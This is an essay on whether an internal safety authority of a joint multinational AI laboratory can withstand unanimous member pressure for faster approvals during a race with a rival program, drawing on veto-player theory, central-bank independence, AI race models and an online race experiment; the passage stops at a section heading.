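# When every member of a joint AI laboratory wants faster safety approvals because a rival is gaining

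## The problem: a safety authority with no ally among its members

A joint AI laboratory is an organisation in which several governments pool money, computing power and researchers to build advanced AI systems. Its advocates usually point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the treaty organisation that ran the first global satellite network. Some designs add a safety authority, a body inside or beside the laboratory whose approval staff need before a hazardous step, such as a large training run (the long computation that produces a new model) or the release of the finished model. The safety authority's principals are the parties who created it and can overrule, fund or abolish it. In a joint laboratory, these are the member states and the management.

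Principals often disagree, and a safety authority can find support in their disagreements. Its position is harder when a rival program, a competing effort that the principals do not control, starts to catch up. Every member government then has a reason to want faster approvals, and so does the director. This is unanimous pressure, in which all the principals push the safety authority toward approval.

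No joint laboratory of this kind is operating yet, though one is close. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are due to start in the second quarter of 2027 and that the aim is to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Until such a laboratory is running, evidence about how it would respond when its safety authority refuses an approval has to come from theory, experiments and safety authorities in other fields.

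### Three designs for a joint laboratory

The proposals differ most in how they treat the outside world. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility that would be the only place on Earth allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition of democracies led by the United States and includes a draft treaty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, addresses "AI bridge powers", countries that have real talent, data and computing power but are too small to stay at the frontier alone.

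| Proposal | Members | Voting rule | Safety body | Rival outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that signs | None given | None separate; safety is the whole consortium's mandate | Illegal under a global moratorium |
| Forethought | Nine founders; others may buy in | Votes follow equity, with 52% for the US; two thirds for major decisions | None standing; members vote on a scaling policy | Possible; China may join or stay out |
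| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, with no list | None given; a preference for speed | None | Yes: the US and China, by design |

In the MAGIC proposal, the problem cannot arise while the ban holds. Signatory states would make cloud providers refuse any training run above a set size, with a suggested threshold of 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for the same consortium, states explicitly that researchers depend on the global cap on computing power to work without falling into a race. Hausenloy and colleagues also describe how the cap could erode. As chips get cheaper and spread, and better algorithms get more out of each chip, a run below the threshold may one day produce a system as capable as those the threshold was meant to stop. They leave aside whether states would agree to the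 ban in the first place. Under their safety rule, the consortium must stop building whenever it cannot prove a system safe, but they assign nobody separate to enforce it. They also concede that unsafe systems will win favour in a competitive environment. If the ban fails, the consortium will therefore have to enforce the rule on itself while competing with a rival.

The founders in Forethought's proposal would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15%. The project would reserve another 10% for countries that abide by its limits on training, and later entrants could buy the remaining 23%. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that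 make up the trained system) or amending the treaty takes two thirds of the vote. The proposal's summary also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty does not.

The United States has 52% of the vote, which is not enough to pass a major decision alone. With all eight other founders it has 67%, just over the threshold. So if the founders agree, they can pass anything in the scheme, including a looser version of the "responsible scaling policy" that is supposed to govern development. Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions.

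The physical safeguards are also meant to guard against defection by one member, which Forethought identifies as the United States. Leaders of every founding member would have access to a kill switch in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, that the United States might not accept the kill switches. Both safeguards are good protection against one member taking the system for itself, but nine members who all wanted to go faster would not use the switches.

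Abecassis and colleagues start from the opposite position, with a laboratory that is already behind. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They warn that a window of opportunity is closing, and they want a governance structure that avoids "lengthy consensus processes", with member states overseeing an appointed leadership that runs its own operations. A country that joins on these grounds does so because it already fears a rival, without any later crisis. But Abecassis and colleagues also argue that the partnership could be useful without leading the frontier, and that customers in high-value industries will pay for reliability. Members who believed this would have a commercial reason to let a safety authority take its time.

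Two other designs come closer to a real safety authority. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives a European laboratory two independent expert boards, one for its mission and one for scaling and deployment, but leaves "ultimate control" with the member countries. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) has the strongest design, in which an act of Congress would give a board of technical experts binding power over a single American government project. Before each major stage (pre-training, post-training, internal use, new permissions for the model), the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and win approval from a supermajority of the board.

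Hastings-Woodhouse considers the racing scenario, in which fear of being overtaken may tempt the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive. The checkpoints are meant to counter that temptation, but they draw their force from a legislature outside the project, which a joint laboratory does not have. Its highest body is the assembly of member states, and here the member states are the ones pushing for faster approvals.

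### Two accounts of capture, and what they assume

A safety authority is captured when it serves those it should check instead of the public. Writing on joint laboratories describes two ways this might happen.

In the first kind of capture, a dominant member state or a small bloc uses its votes, its money or the data centres on its soil to get the decisions it wants. An essay on a "CERN for AI" from Chatham House, the London policy institute, proposes CERN's own constitution as the remedy. Each member state sends two delegates to the council, one for the government and one for national science, but has a single vote, and a simple majority decides, so no state can abuse its position. The founding convention also gives CERN the immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, which leave it better insulated from political pressure than any national laboratory. The other member states and a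 management with its own legal standing can therefore both resist an overbearing state.

In the second account, management is at fault. Managers know more than their overseers and want the project to succeed. The science of AI risk is unsettled, so people inside any project will range from cautious to relaxed, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects organisational incentives to favour those with less conservative assessments. Chatham House adds a commercial variant, in which technology firms with far more expertise and money than the public sector come to steer the laboratory. The remedy in this account is the member states, whose number and variety make the institution hard for a special interest to capture. Petropoulos and colleagues likewise give a board of member representatives the job of protecting the mission.

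So in one account, an independent management is supposed to resist the states, and in the other, watchful states are supposed to resist the management. This design is sensible as long as the management and the states want different things.

Suppose a safety authority holds up a training run for three months because tests for deceptive behaviour came back unclear. In an ordinary year, if one member demanded an override, the others would oppose it because they would suspect that member of wanting the model early for its own firms. The members would also oppose a director who tried to bury the test results. Now suppose intelligence agencies report that a rival program is four months behind and catching up. The delay threatens a lead that every member shares and that the director's reputation depends on. A government that would have protested an override last year keeps quiet, and may be relieved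 that someone else raised the matter first. Both checks are gone, although nobody has broken a voting rule or bribed an official.

Even an honest safety authority can refuse approval on good grounds and be overridden, meaning that the principals decide to proceed anyway or change the rule that lets it refuse. Formal theories of delegation reach the same conclusion, since they trace an agency's independence to disagreements among those who could overrule it. When the principals all want faster approvals, a refusal is protected only by the override cost, meaning the delay, publicity, liability or political damage they must accept to get their way.

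A large lead would keep the situation from arising. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies partly because a clear lead would reduce the pressure to race and leave proper time for testing. That seems right, but this protection disappears when the rival catches up, which is when the safety authority needs it.

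Unanimity may also be uncommon, because members do not gain equally from speed. A country that hosts the data centres may fear an accident more than its partners do, and a country with no AI industry gains less from finishing first. All members will want faster approvals only if their shared fear of the rival outweighs these differences, and whether it usually does is an empirical question.

### Pressure and persuasion

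The members may be right to want faster approvals. If the rival is careless, a three-month delay could give the lead to the more dangerous program, which would make waiting the riskier choice. A safety authority that changed its mind for this reason would be doing its job, so an approval made under competition is not always a failure.

Persuasion means giving the authority a reason that bears on the danger and would carry the same weight if a stranger gave it. Pressure works through the authority's concern for its own budget, its members' reappointment and its continued existence. The same people usually use both in the same meeting, which makes them hard to tell apart afterwards. Two features of a joint laboratory make this even harder.

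The safety authority may have no mandate to consider a rival's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety and give the tracking of foreign programs to a separate geopolitics division. The board would then judge whether a model is safe without considering, for example, that a rival is four months behind. Members who think the rival's progress justifies faster approval would have to override the board openly and take responsibility for doing so. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the line between safety and geopolitics is blurred in practice, and that worries about competitiveness could unintentionally shift a board's tolerance for risk.

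The news about the rival will probably also come from the members' intelligence services, so the parties who want the approval will supply the main argument for it. The safety authority cannot easily check their estimate, and the members would be just as unanimous if the services had made an honest mistake about the rival's progress.

### Four forms of relaxation

Relaxation is a loosening of safety control. It takes four forms.

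A *lower standard* means that the authority accepts more danger than before. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designs to show an expected frequency of less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. Changing the limit to one in 1,000 years would lower the standard. Somebody normally has to write such a change down, so this form is the easiest to find in an archive.

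A *shorter review* keeps the same standard but reduces the review time. This can be harmless if the authority gets more staff or starts work before the application is complete. It can also mean that reviewers examine less of the application.

*Thinner evidence* means the authority decides on less evidence than it used to demand. An AI laboratory might offer tests on a smaller model, developers' results that no outsider has checked, or a promise to finish testing after release. The written standard stays the same, but the authority has less reason to believe the system meets it.

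A *route around the authority* keeps a decision from reaching the reviewers, so the standard, timetable and evidence stay the same. Management might relabel a training run as an experiment, or a member might move the run to a national data centre. The rules may also provide a route, through an exemption clause that lets a named official set aside a safety rule on stated grounds.

The four forms overlap. For example, a review cut from three months to three weeks will often produce thinner evidence, whether or not anyone planned it. The distinction still matters because officials who say they never lowered their standards may be telling the truth even if one of the other three forms occurred.

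### Five questions for every case

There are many historical cases of hurried safety approval, but some are much better documented than others. Accidents lead to inquiries, which produce records. There are fewer records of authorities that gave way without consequences or held firm without fuss. The cases also differ in who pushed for faster approval and why, so we ask the same five questions about each.

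1. Were the principals really unanimous? A finance ministry or a rival branch of the armed forces may have wanted delay. If so, the safety authority had an ally, and its survival says little about what happens without one.

2. Was a rival the reason? Budgets, elections and epidemics also hurry safety authorities. These cases still bear on the problem, but less directly, because people who agree that an enemy must not get ahead may well disagree about the value of saving money.

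3. What was relaxed? The answer is one or more of the four forms, or nothing. Where nothing gave way, the next two questions become the important ones.

4. What did the law require? An authority with a binding veto is in a different position from one that could only advise. It also matters whether the principals broke the rule, used an exemption already in it, or changed it first.

5. Who, if anyone, broke ranks? It might be a member government, a manager, an inspector on the authority's own staff, or someone outside altogether, such as a judge or a journalist. If a refusal stood against principals who had all seemed to want approval, somebody made it stand, and the design of a joint laboratory depends a good deal on whether that person held an office that a treaty could create.

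## Theory: why independence depends on disagreement

Political scientists have a theory of when an agency can defy the people who created it. They developed it for legislatures, courts and central banks, but it applies to a safety authority with little change.

The central idea is the veto player, which *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines as an individual or collective actor who has to agree before a policy can change. The president, the House and the Senate are veto players under the United States constitution, and the governing parties are veto players in a coalition government. In a joint laboratory whose members can change the safety rules only unanimously, every member state is a veto player.

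Disagreement among its creators gives an agency freedom. If some of them dislike how the agency applies its mandate, they have to pass a new rule that every veto player prefers to what the agency has done. If every possible change would leave at least one veto player worse off, the agency's version stands. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, adds that having several veto players gives bureaucrats room to play their principals off against each other. He credits the argument to Hammond and Knott (1996), whose *Who Controls the Bureaucracy* models American agencies that answer to both the president and Congress.

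The version closest to a joint laboratory comes from Tsebelis and Garrett (2001), in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*. They place seven governments on a line, numbered 1 to 7 from the least to the most eager for European integration. The European Commission or the European Court of Justice first decides how to apply existing law, and the governments can then overrule that decision with a new law. If a new law needs all seven votes, the governments can't overrule any policy between the positions of governments 1 and 7. If it needs five votes, that range shrinks to between the positions of governments 3 and 5. Under simple majority, it shrinks to the position of government 4, which leaves the Commission or the Court no discretion.

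Tsebelis and Garrett argue that even if governments foresee this, they would have to agree on any tighter rules written in advance, which is harder when every government has a veto.

European history fits the model reasonably well. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s the governments decided by unanimity, and the Court pushed integration forward with little fear that they would overrule it. Its role declined after they moved to qualified majority voting, and Tsebelis cites research that found it became less activist. He also cites a finding that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, became more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two houses of parliament.

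The evidence is weaker for other kinds of agency. Keefer and Stasavage (2003) argue in *The limits of delegation* that whether veto players make monetary promises more credible depends partly on who controls the agenda and whether the veto players have handed policy to an independent agency. Gilardi (2007) compared the formal independence of central banks and regulatory agencies in Western Europe and found a puzzle that casts doubt on the usual explanations, so what holds for central banks may not hold for regulators.

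Having many veto players normally makes policy hard to change, but Tsebelis notes that large changes become possible when all of them want to move in the same direction. The members of a joint laboratory are in this position when they all want faster safety approvals.

### Five members and one limit

Suppose the safety authority's policy is a single limit, the highest percentage risk of a serious accident at which it will approve a training run. The laboratory has five members, who can change the limit only if all five agree. Their ideal limits are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 percent, and each member likes a limit less the further it is from their ideal. The authority's own ideal limit is 1 percent.

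The authority can keep the limit at 1. Four members would like a higher limit, but the member whose ideal is 1 would lose from any change and votes no. The members couldn't overturn any other limit up to 6 either, since a move in either direction would hurt at least one of them. The veto therefore protects a lax authority as well as a cautious one. An authority that wanted a limit of 6 could keep it even if four of the five members objected.

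Now a rival program gains ground and every member's ideal rises by 4 points, to 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The authority still wants 1, but all five members now want something higher, so the unanimity rule no longer stops them. If the authority refuses to move, the limit will end up between 5 and 9, depending on who drafts the members' proposal. The most cautious member would propose 5. The member whose ideal is 10 could propose a limit just under 9, and even the most cautious member would accept it, because it is slightly closer to 5 than 1 is.

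The authority does better by raising the limit to 5 itself before anyone calls a vote. The most cautious member then has the limit it wants and will block any further increase. If the limit is below 5, all five members still gain from raising it. At 3, for example, they could agree to raise it to almost 7.

One hold-out can change this completely, depending on which member it is. If the most cautious member stays at 1 while the other four move, the authority can hold 1 again without a majority or even a second ally. If only the member that began at 6 stays put, the lowest ideal in the group is still 5, and the authority gains nothing.

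Override cost helps in a different way. Suppose each member loses one unit for every point between the limit and its ideal, and an override costs each member 3 units. The authority can now hold 2. The most cautious member would gain 3 units from a move from 2 to 5, which only equals the cost of the override, so it has no reason to agree. If the cost were 4 units, the authority could hold 1, as if the rival had never appeared. If the authority insisted on 1 when the cost was 3, all five members would gain from an override, and the new limit would land between 4 and 6.

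The table gives the strictest limit that the authority can hold under three voting rules.

| Votes needed to change the limit | Before the rival gains | After the rival gains | After, with an override cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 7% | 4% |
| 4 of 5 | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1% | 5% | 2% |

A stricter voting rule helps protect the authority in every column, because the members still disagree about how far to go. But the limit rises by 4 points in every row, and no voting rule is stricter than unanimity. If all five members wanted exactly 7, the limit would be 7 under any rule, because voting rules protect the authority only to the extent that its principals disagree. Override cost does not depend on disagreement, and 3 units of it lower the limit by 3 points in every row.

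Admitting more members does not help either, unless a newcomer is more cautious than everyone already there. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a veto player whose position lies between those of the others has no effect on what can change. Ten new members with ideals between 5 and 10 would leave the limit at 5, while one new member with an ideal of 3 would lower it to 3. Chatham House expected a large and varied membership to protect a joint laboratory against special interests, but the number of members does not protect it against a fear they all share.

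The authority's independence may depend on the rule for dismissing its head rather than the formal rule for changing the limit. Tsebelis and Garrett assume that governments choose the commissioners but cannot remove them. If a simple majority of the laboratory's members could dismiss the head of the safety authority, the authority would have to satisfy the member at 7 instead of the member at 5, even though changing the limit still required unanimity. Governments can also disobey without changing any rule. Tsebelis and Garrett cite evidence that the European Court adjusts its decisions to avoid being disobeyed.

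### Concessions that leave no override on record

In the example, the members get a limit of 5 without voting, making a threat or holding a meeting, because the authority works out what they would do and does it first. Tsebelis and Garrett assume that agencies prefer to act first because a public defeat would harm their reputation for impartiality.

*Why Do Institutions Matter* (Lohmann 2003) describes the same behaviour in central bankers. When circumstances are extreme, a central banker gives way to the government up to the point where giving way is no better than dismissal. The government therefore gets part of what it wanted without ever having to dismiss anyone or overrule the bank.

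This makes the historical record hard to interpret. A safety authority may never have been overridden because it is too strong for anyone to try, or because it is so accommodating that no one needs to. Counting overrides cannot distinguish these cases, so it is more useful to ask whether the authority's approvals changed when the rival gained ground, and whether anything other than the rival could explain the change.

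The authority could also concede by keeping the 1 percent risk limit in its rules but accepting weaker tests, so that training runs with a true risk of 5 percent pass.

On this theory, an override in the archive needs an explanation. The authority may have misjudged how far its principals would go, or someone may have preferred to object on the record, as in the dissent over the Fermi reactor in the United States.

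### McCallum's objection and Lohmann's escape clause

In a calm year, the members might agree that 1 percent is the right limit and foresee that a race would tempt them to abandon it. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, and they have studied it mostly in monetary policy. A government wants people to expect low inflation. If workers and firms expect high inflation, they write it into their wage contracts, and the central bank must then either allow the inflation or depress employment. Many economists have proposed an independent central bank as the solution, because a government that has given up control of the money supply cannot give in to the temptation to inflate.

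McCallum (1995) objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that if the lack of a binding commitment is a problem, the central bank and the government share it. On this view, delegation only moves the problem, because a government that cannot bind itself to low inflation cannot bind itself to leave the bank alone either. In *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum extended the objection to contracts between governments and central banks. The government is a party to such a contract, and if it wants inflation it has no reason to enforce the terms.

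The five-member example supports McCallum as long as members lose nothing by overriding the authority. Members who would have dropped their own 1 percent limit in a race will drop the authority's limit for the same reason.

Lohmann had published an answer in 1992, which McCallum's paper cites. In Lohmann's model, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can still overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The government can therefore still break its promise, and McCallum is right that the temptation remains. But because of the penalty, the government will break its promise only when it has a lot to gain.

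A rule that allows exceptions at a known penalty can be more credible than one that allows none. Lohmann gives the example of a 2 percent inflation target, which no sensible government would keep through a bank run, a natural disaster or a war. If the target has no exceptions, people know the government will abandon it at some point but have to guess when. If the government can override the target by accepting a known penalty, people can work out which shocks are too small to justify doing so.

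The same reasoning applies to the laboratory. With an override cost of 3, the authority can keep the limit at 1 for any rise of up to 3 points in the members' ideals. If their ideals rise by 4, the limit goes to 2, and if they rise by 10, it goes to 8. The limit therefore stays fixed in ordinary alarms and loosens only in extreme ones. An absolute 1 percent limit would look stronger, but if people didn't believe the members would keep it in a real emergency, they might start planning around it at the first sign of trouble.

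Lohmann compares this to a *Sollbruchstelle*, the German engineering term for a part designed to break first under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. In a joint laboratory, the equivalent could be a procedure for overriding a single refusal by the safety authority. Members who can use it have less reason to abolish the authority altogether.

This answers McCallum only if the cost is harder for the members to remove than the rule. If they could repeal both in the same meeting, the commitment problem would only have moved again.

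### Who makes an override expensive

Lohmann argues that the penalty for breaking a promise comes from an audience, meaning people outside the decision who can see the promise broken and do something about it. Lohmann contrasts a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes in front of a priest and their relatives. It is much harder to dispute what was promised at the wedding than at the dinner. Likewise, a government can explain away a vague assurance more easily than the dismissal of a central banker, which is front-page news.

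Audiences differ in what they notice and what they can do. Voters can throw a government out, but they follow few details and cannot easily tell a justified exception from a bad one, while specialists can tell but have little power. Lohmann thinks the Bundesbank worked well because it had several audiences with different interests. The governments of the German regions, for example, cared little about inflation but a great deal about their right to appoint most of the bank's council. When the central government tried to reorganise the bank in the 1950s and again after reunification, the regions resisted. Both times the government got roughly what it wanted, but only after delay and political damage.

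This suggests that a safety authority should look for allies whose interest in protecting it does not depend on the race. A national parliament or scientific academy with the right to appoint some of the authority's members might defend that right even if it shared the government's fear of the rival. Treaty clauses can also make it harder to interfere with the authority, for instance by requiring the laboratory's members to publish their reasons.

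International bodies are at a disadvantage here. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments on condition that they reform their economies, and Lohmann attributes its poor record partly to the lack of an audience. Voters in the rich member countries do not follow what the IMF does, so their governments do not care much either. A joint AI laboratory would probably attract more attention than the IMF's loan conditions, but much of its work would be secret, so people could not punish overrides they never heard about.

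The audience may also excuse an override. In Lohmann's theory, a good audience forgives exceptions that circumstances justify, and many people will see a rival about to overtake the laboratory as such a circumstance. The override cost could then fall at the same time as the members' ideals rise. If the cost fell from 3 units to 1 in the example, the strictest limit the authority could hold would go from 2 to 4. This seems to me the main weakness in relying on publicity, because fear of the rival could spread from the members to the public that is supposed to restrain them.

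Founders may also be unwilling to set a high penalty for overrides in the first place. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, point out that breaking a stronger commitment to an exchange rate carries a larger penalty, and that policymakers are reluctant to make strong commitments largely for this reason. Governments that join a laboratory because they already fear a rival have a motive to keep the penalty for overrides low.

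### What the model omits

The authority in the example cares only about where the limit ends up, but real officials also care about what they sign. An engineer who thinks it wrong to sign for a risk above 1 percent may refuse to concede a limit of 5 percent, even knowing that the members could then impose 9 percent. In the model, this refusal is a mistake. But it forces the members to act openly, which may make the next override harder.

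Tsebelis deliberately starts from policies instead of norms or culture, while Lohmann thinks norms and expectations shape how monetary institutions work more than their formal rules do. McCallum also argues, more encouragingly for a safety authority, that central bankers without any binding commitment need not produce high inflation, because nothing compels them to inflate when they have the opportunity. Safety officials could likewise hold to a standard because they believe in it. But professional norms can also push officials toward faster approvals if the profession comes to believe that losing the race is the greater danger.

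In the model, everyone also knows everyone else's preferences exactly. An authority that has to guess may concede too much. If it thinks the most cautious member wants 7 when that member would accept 5, it concedes 2 points more than it needed to. Members therefore have a reason to sound more determined than they are. The risk is also uncertain, and what looks like a clash of preferences may be a dispute about whether a given AI model is dangerous. New test results could settle such a dispute, whereas in the example members change their positions only in response to the rival.

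Finally, the example leaves out time by having the members vote only once, while real governments meet again, lose elections and change their minds. Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, use the theory of repeated games to dispute the claim that political systems must choose between keeping their policies stable and adapting them, and argue that some countries can be better at both. A member that expects to be the cautious one next year has a reason to defend the authority now, even if it wants this particular approval.

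Later disagreement can also keep a loosened limit in place. Suppose the rival falls back and the members' ideals return to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the authority had raised the limit to 5 on its own initiative, it can go back to 1, and the most cautious member's veto will again protect that limit. If the members had instead written 5 into the rules, lowering it would need all five votes. The member whose ideal is 6 would veto the change, and the limit would stay at 5 long after the race had ended.

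## Models, experiments and war games of technology races

The five-member example assumed that every member would tolerate 4 more points of risk once the rival gained ground. Race models are meant to explain why a competitor would accept more risk in that situation. Most of them treat each competitor as a single decision-maker with no safety authority inside it, which fairly describes a joint laboratory whose members and management all want the same thing.

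### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI works safely. A team that wins with precautions of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

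Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own, and calculate the probability of disaster. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capability can be anything up to 2. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so capability matters more here than skipping precautions.

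| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing have no reason to reduce their precautions. If a team drops 1% of its precautions, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But the risk of disaster also rises by one percentage point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so the two effects cancel out.

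When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions to compensate for their weakness. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1 takes half of the possible precautions, while a team with the maximum capability takes all of them. The stronger team still wins, so a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is known, precautions depend on the size of the lead, and even two excellent teams will race recklessly if they are close in capability.

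At an enmity of 1, the trailing team considers defeat as bad as disaster, so it would drop every precaution if that were enough to win. The leader can stay ahead only if its precautions are no larger than its lead. With a lead of 0.8, it takes precautions of 0.8 and runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the rival closes the gap to 0.2, the leader's risk rises to 80 percent, even though its technology and values have not changed.

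Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, as a joint laboratory does. In their model, if four of five teams merged and one rival stayed outside, the risk of disaster when teams know one another's capabilities would fall from 67 to 42 percent. But the merged team would still take fewer precautions as its lead shrank.

The model has no safety authority, but we can add one. In one example, the laboratory leads a rival by 0.3 and the enmity is 1. If the members decide, the laboratory takes precautions of 0.3, wins, and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If the authority requires precautions of 0.8, the rival can win with precautions just below 0.5, so the laboratory loses the race but the risk falls to about 50 percent. An intermediate standard of 0.5 is worse than either, because the rival wins with precautions just below 0.2 and the risk is about 80 percent.

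Members with an enmity of 1 would still override the authority, because a dangerous victory is worth 0.3 to them and a defeat is worth nothing. A member with an enmity below 0.4 would do better under the authority's standard of 0.8, so the members would no longer be unanimous. These results assume that the rival knows the laboratory's exact position and takes as many precautions as it can, whereas a careless rival would take fewer.

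### When a small lead decides the race

In this model the higher score always wins. Real research also involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds to the model. The paper builds on Trager and others' earlier safety-performance trade-off, in which a state divides limited resources between making a technology powerful and making it safe. It introduces decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77 percent at 6 and 98 percent at 20.

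Risk mostly rises with decisiveness, because teams gain little from cutting precautions when doing so barely changes their odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's capability makes a disaster more likely. It does in the table above, with two teams and an enmity of 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in highly decisive races, and in their worked example the effect reverses at a decisiveness of 6. Below that, public knowledge lowers the risk, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less.

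They illustrate this with the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell what extra effort would achieve, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it drastically increased its spending. An AI race is closer to the situation in 1942 if more computing power reliably produces a better model.

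The loser of an AI race can also cause an accident, because training runs may be hazardous before anyone wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome in their model, both states take fewer precautions, because each state's precautions slow only that state but also protect its rival.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In these cases, the danger from the rival begins when it closes the gap, which is also when a joint laboratory's members are most likely to agree on faster approvals.

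*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote less of it to safety and more to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. It models two countries that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to pause.

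In the basic version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping development ends the danger, and a higher risk shortens the race. If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, only growth in the danger restrains the race. Even a severe danger has no such effect if it is constant, because firms that already live with it have little left to protect. A safety authority that calls the next model dangerous may therefore face the reply that the current ones are dangerous too, and it will need to show how much risk the next one adds.

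### A race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play an AI race game online. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

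A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a personal setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Under these rules, choosing Unsafe occasionally is very tempting. Suppose two players in the 90 percent group both choose Safe for nine rounds. They tie, and each earns 59 points (100 points are worth £2). If one had chosen Unsafe once, that player would have won the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect about 7 points.

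The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, who chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they raced. The researchers later added a group facing a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

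The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weaker than the title suggests. In one of the two fullest statistical models, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other, it was not significant (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply to cases where players and their opponents had chosen Safe in the previous round. In simpler models that pool all situations, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

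The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the simpler models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. But even this effect shrank and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in an analysis that allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, so part of the apparent copying may reflect those differences.

The experiment shows that ordinary people will take large risks in a race without hating their opponent or fearing for their country, but it cannot show how often governments would. A setback in the game cost the winner a few pounds and hurt nobody else, while an AI accident could harm people who had no part in the race. The players decided alone and within two minutes, whereas a government has lawyers, ministries and a parliament that can slow it down. Nobody in the game could veto an Unsafe move. Adding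 a player who could, and whom the others could overrule at a price, would test the problem of unanimous pressure more directly.

### Role-players in government and industry

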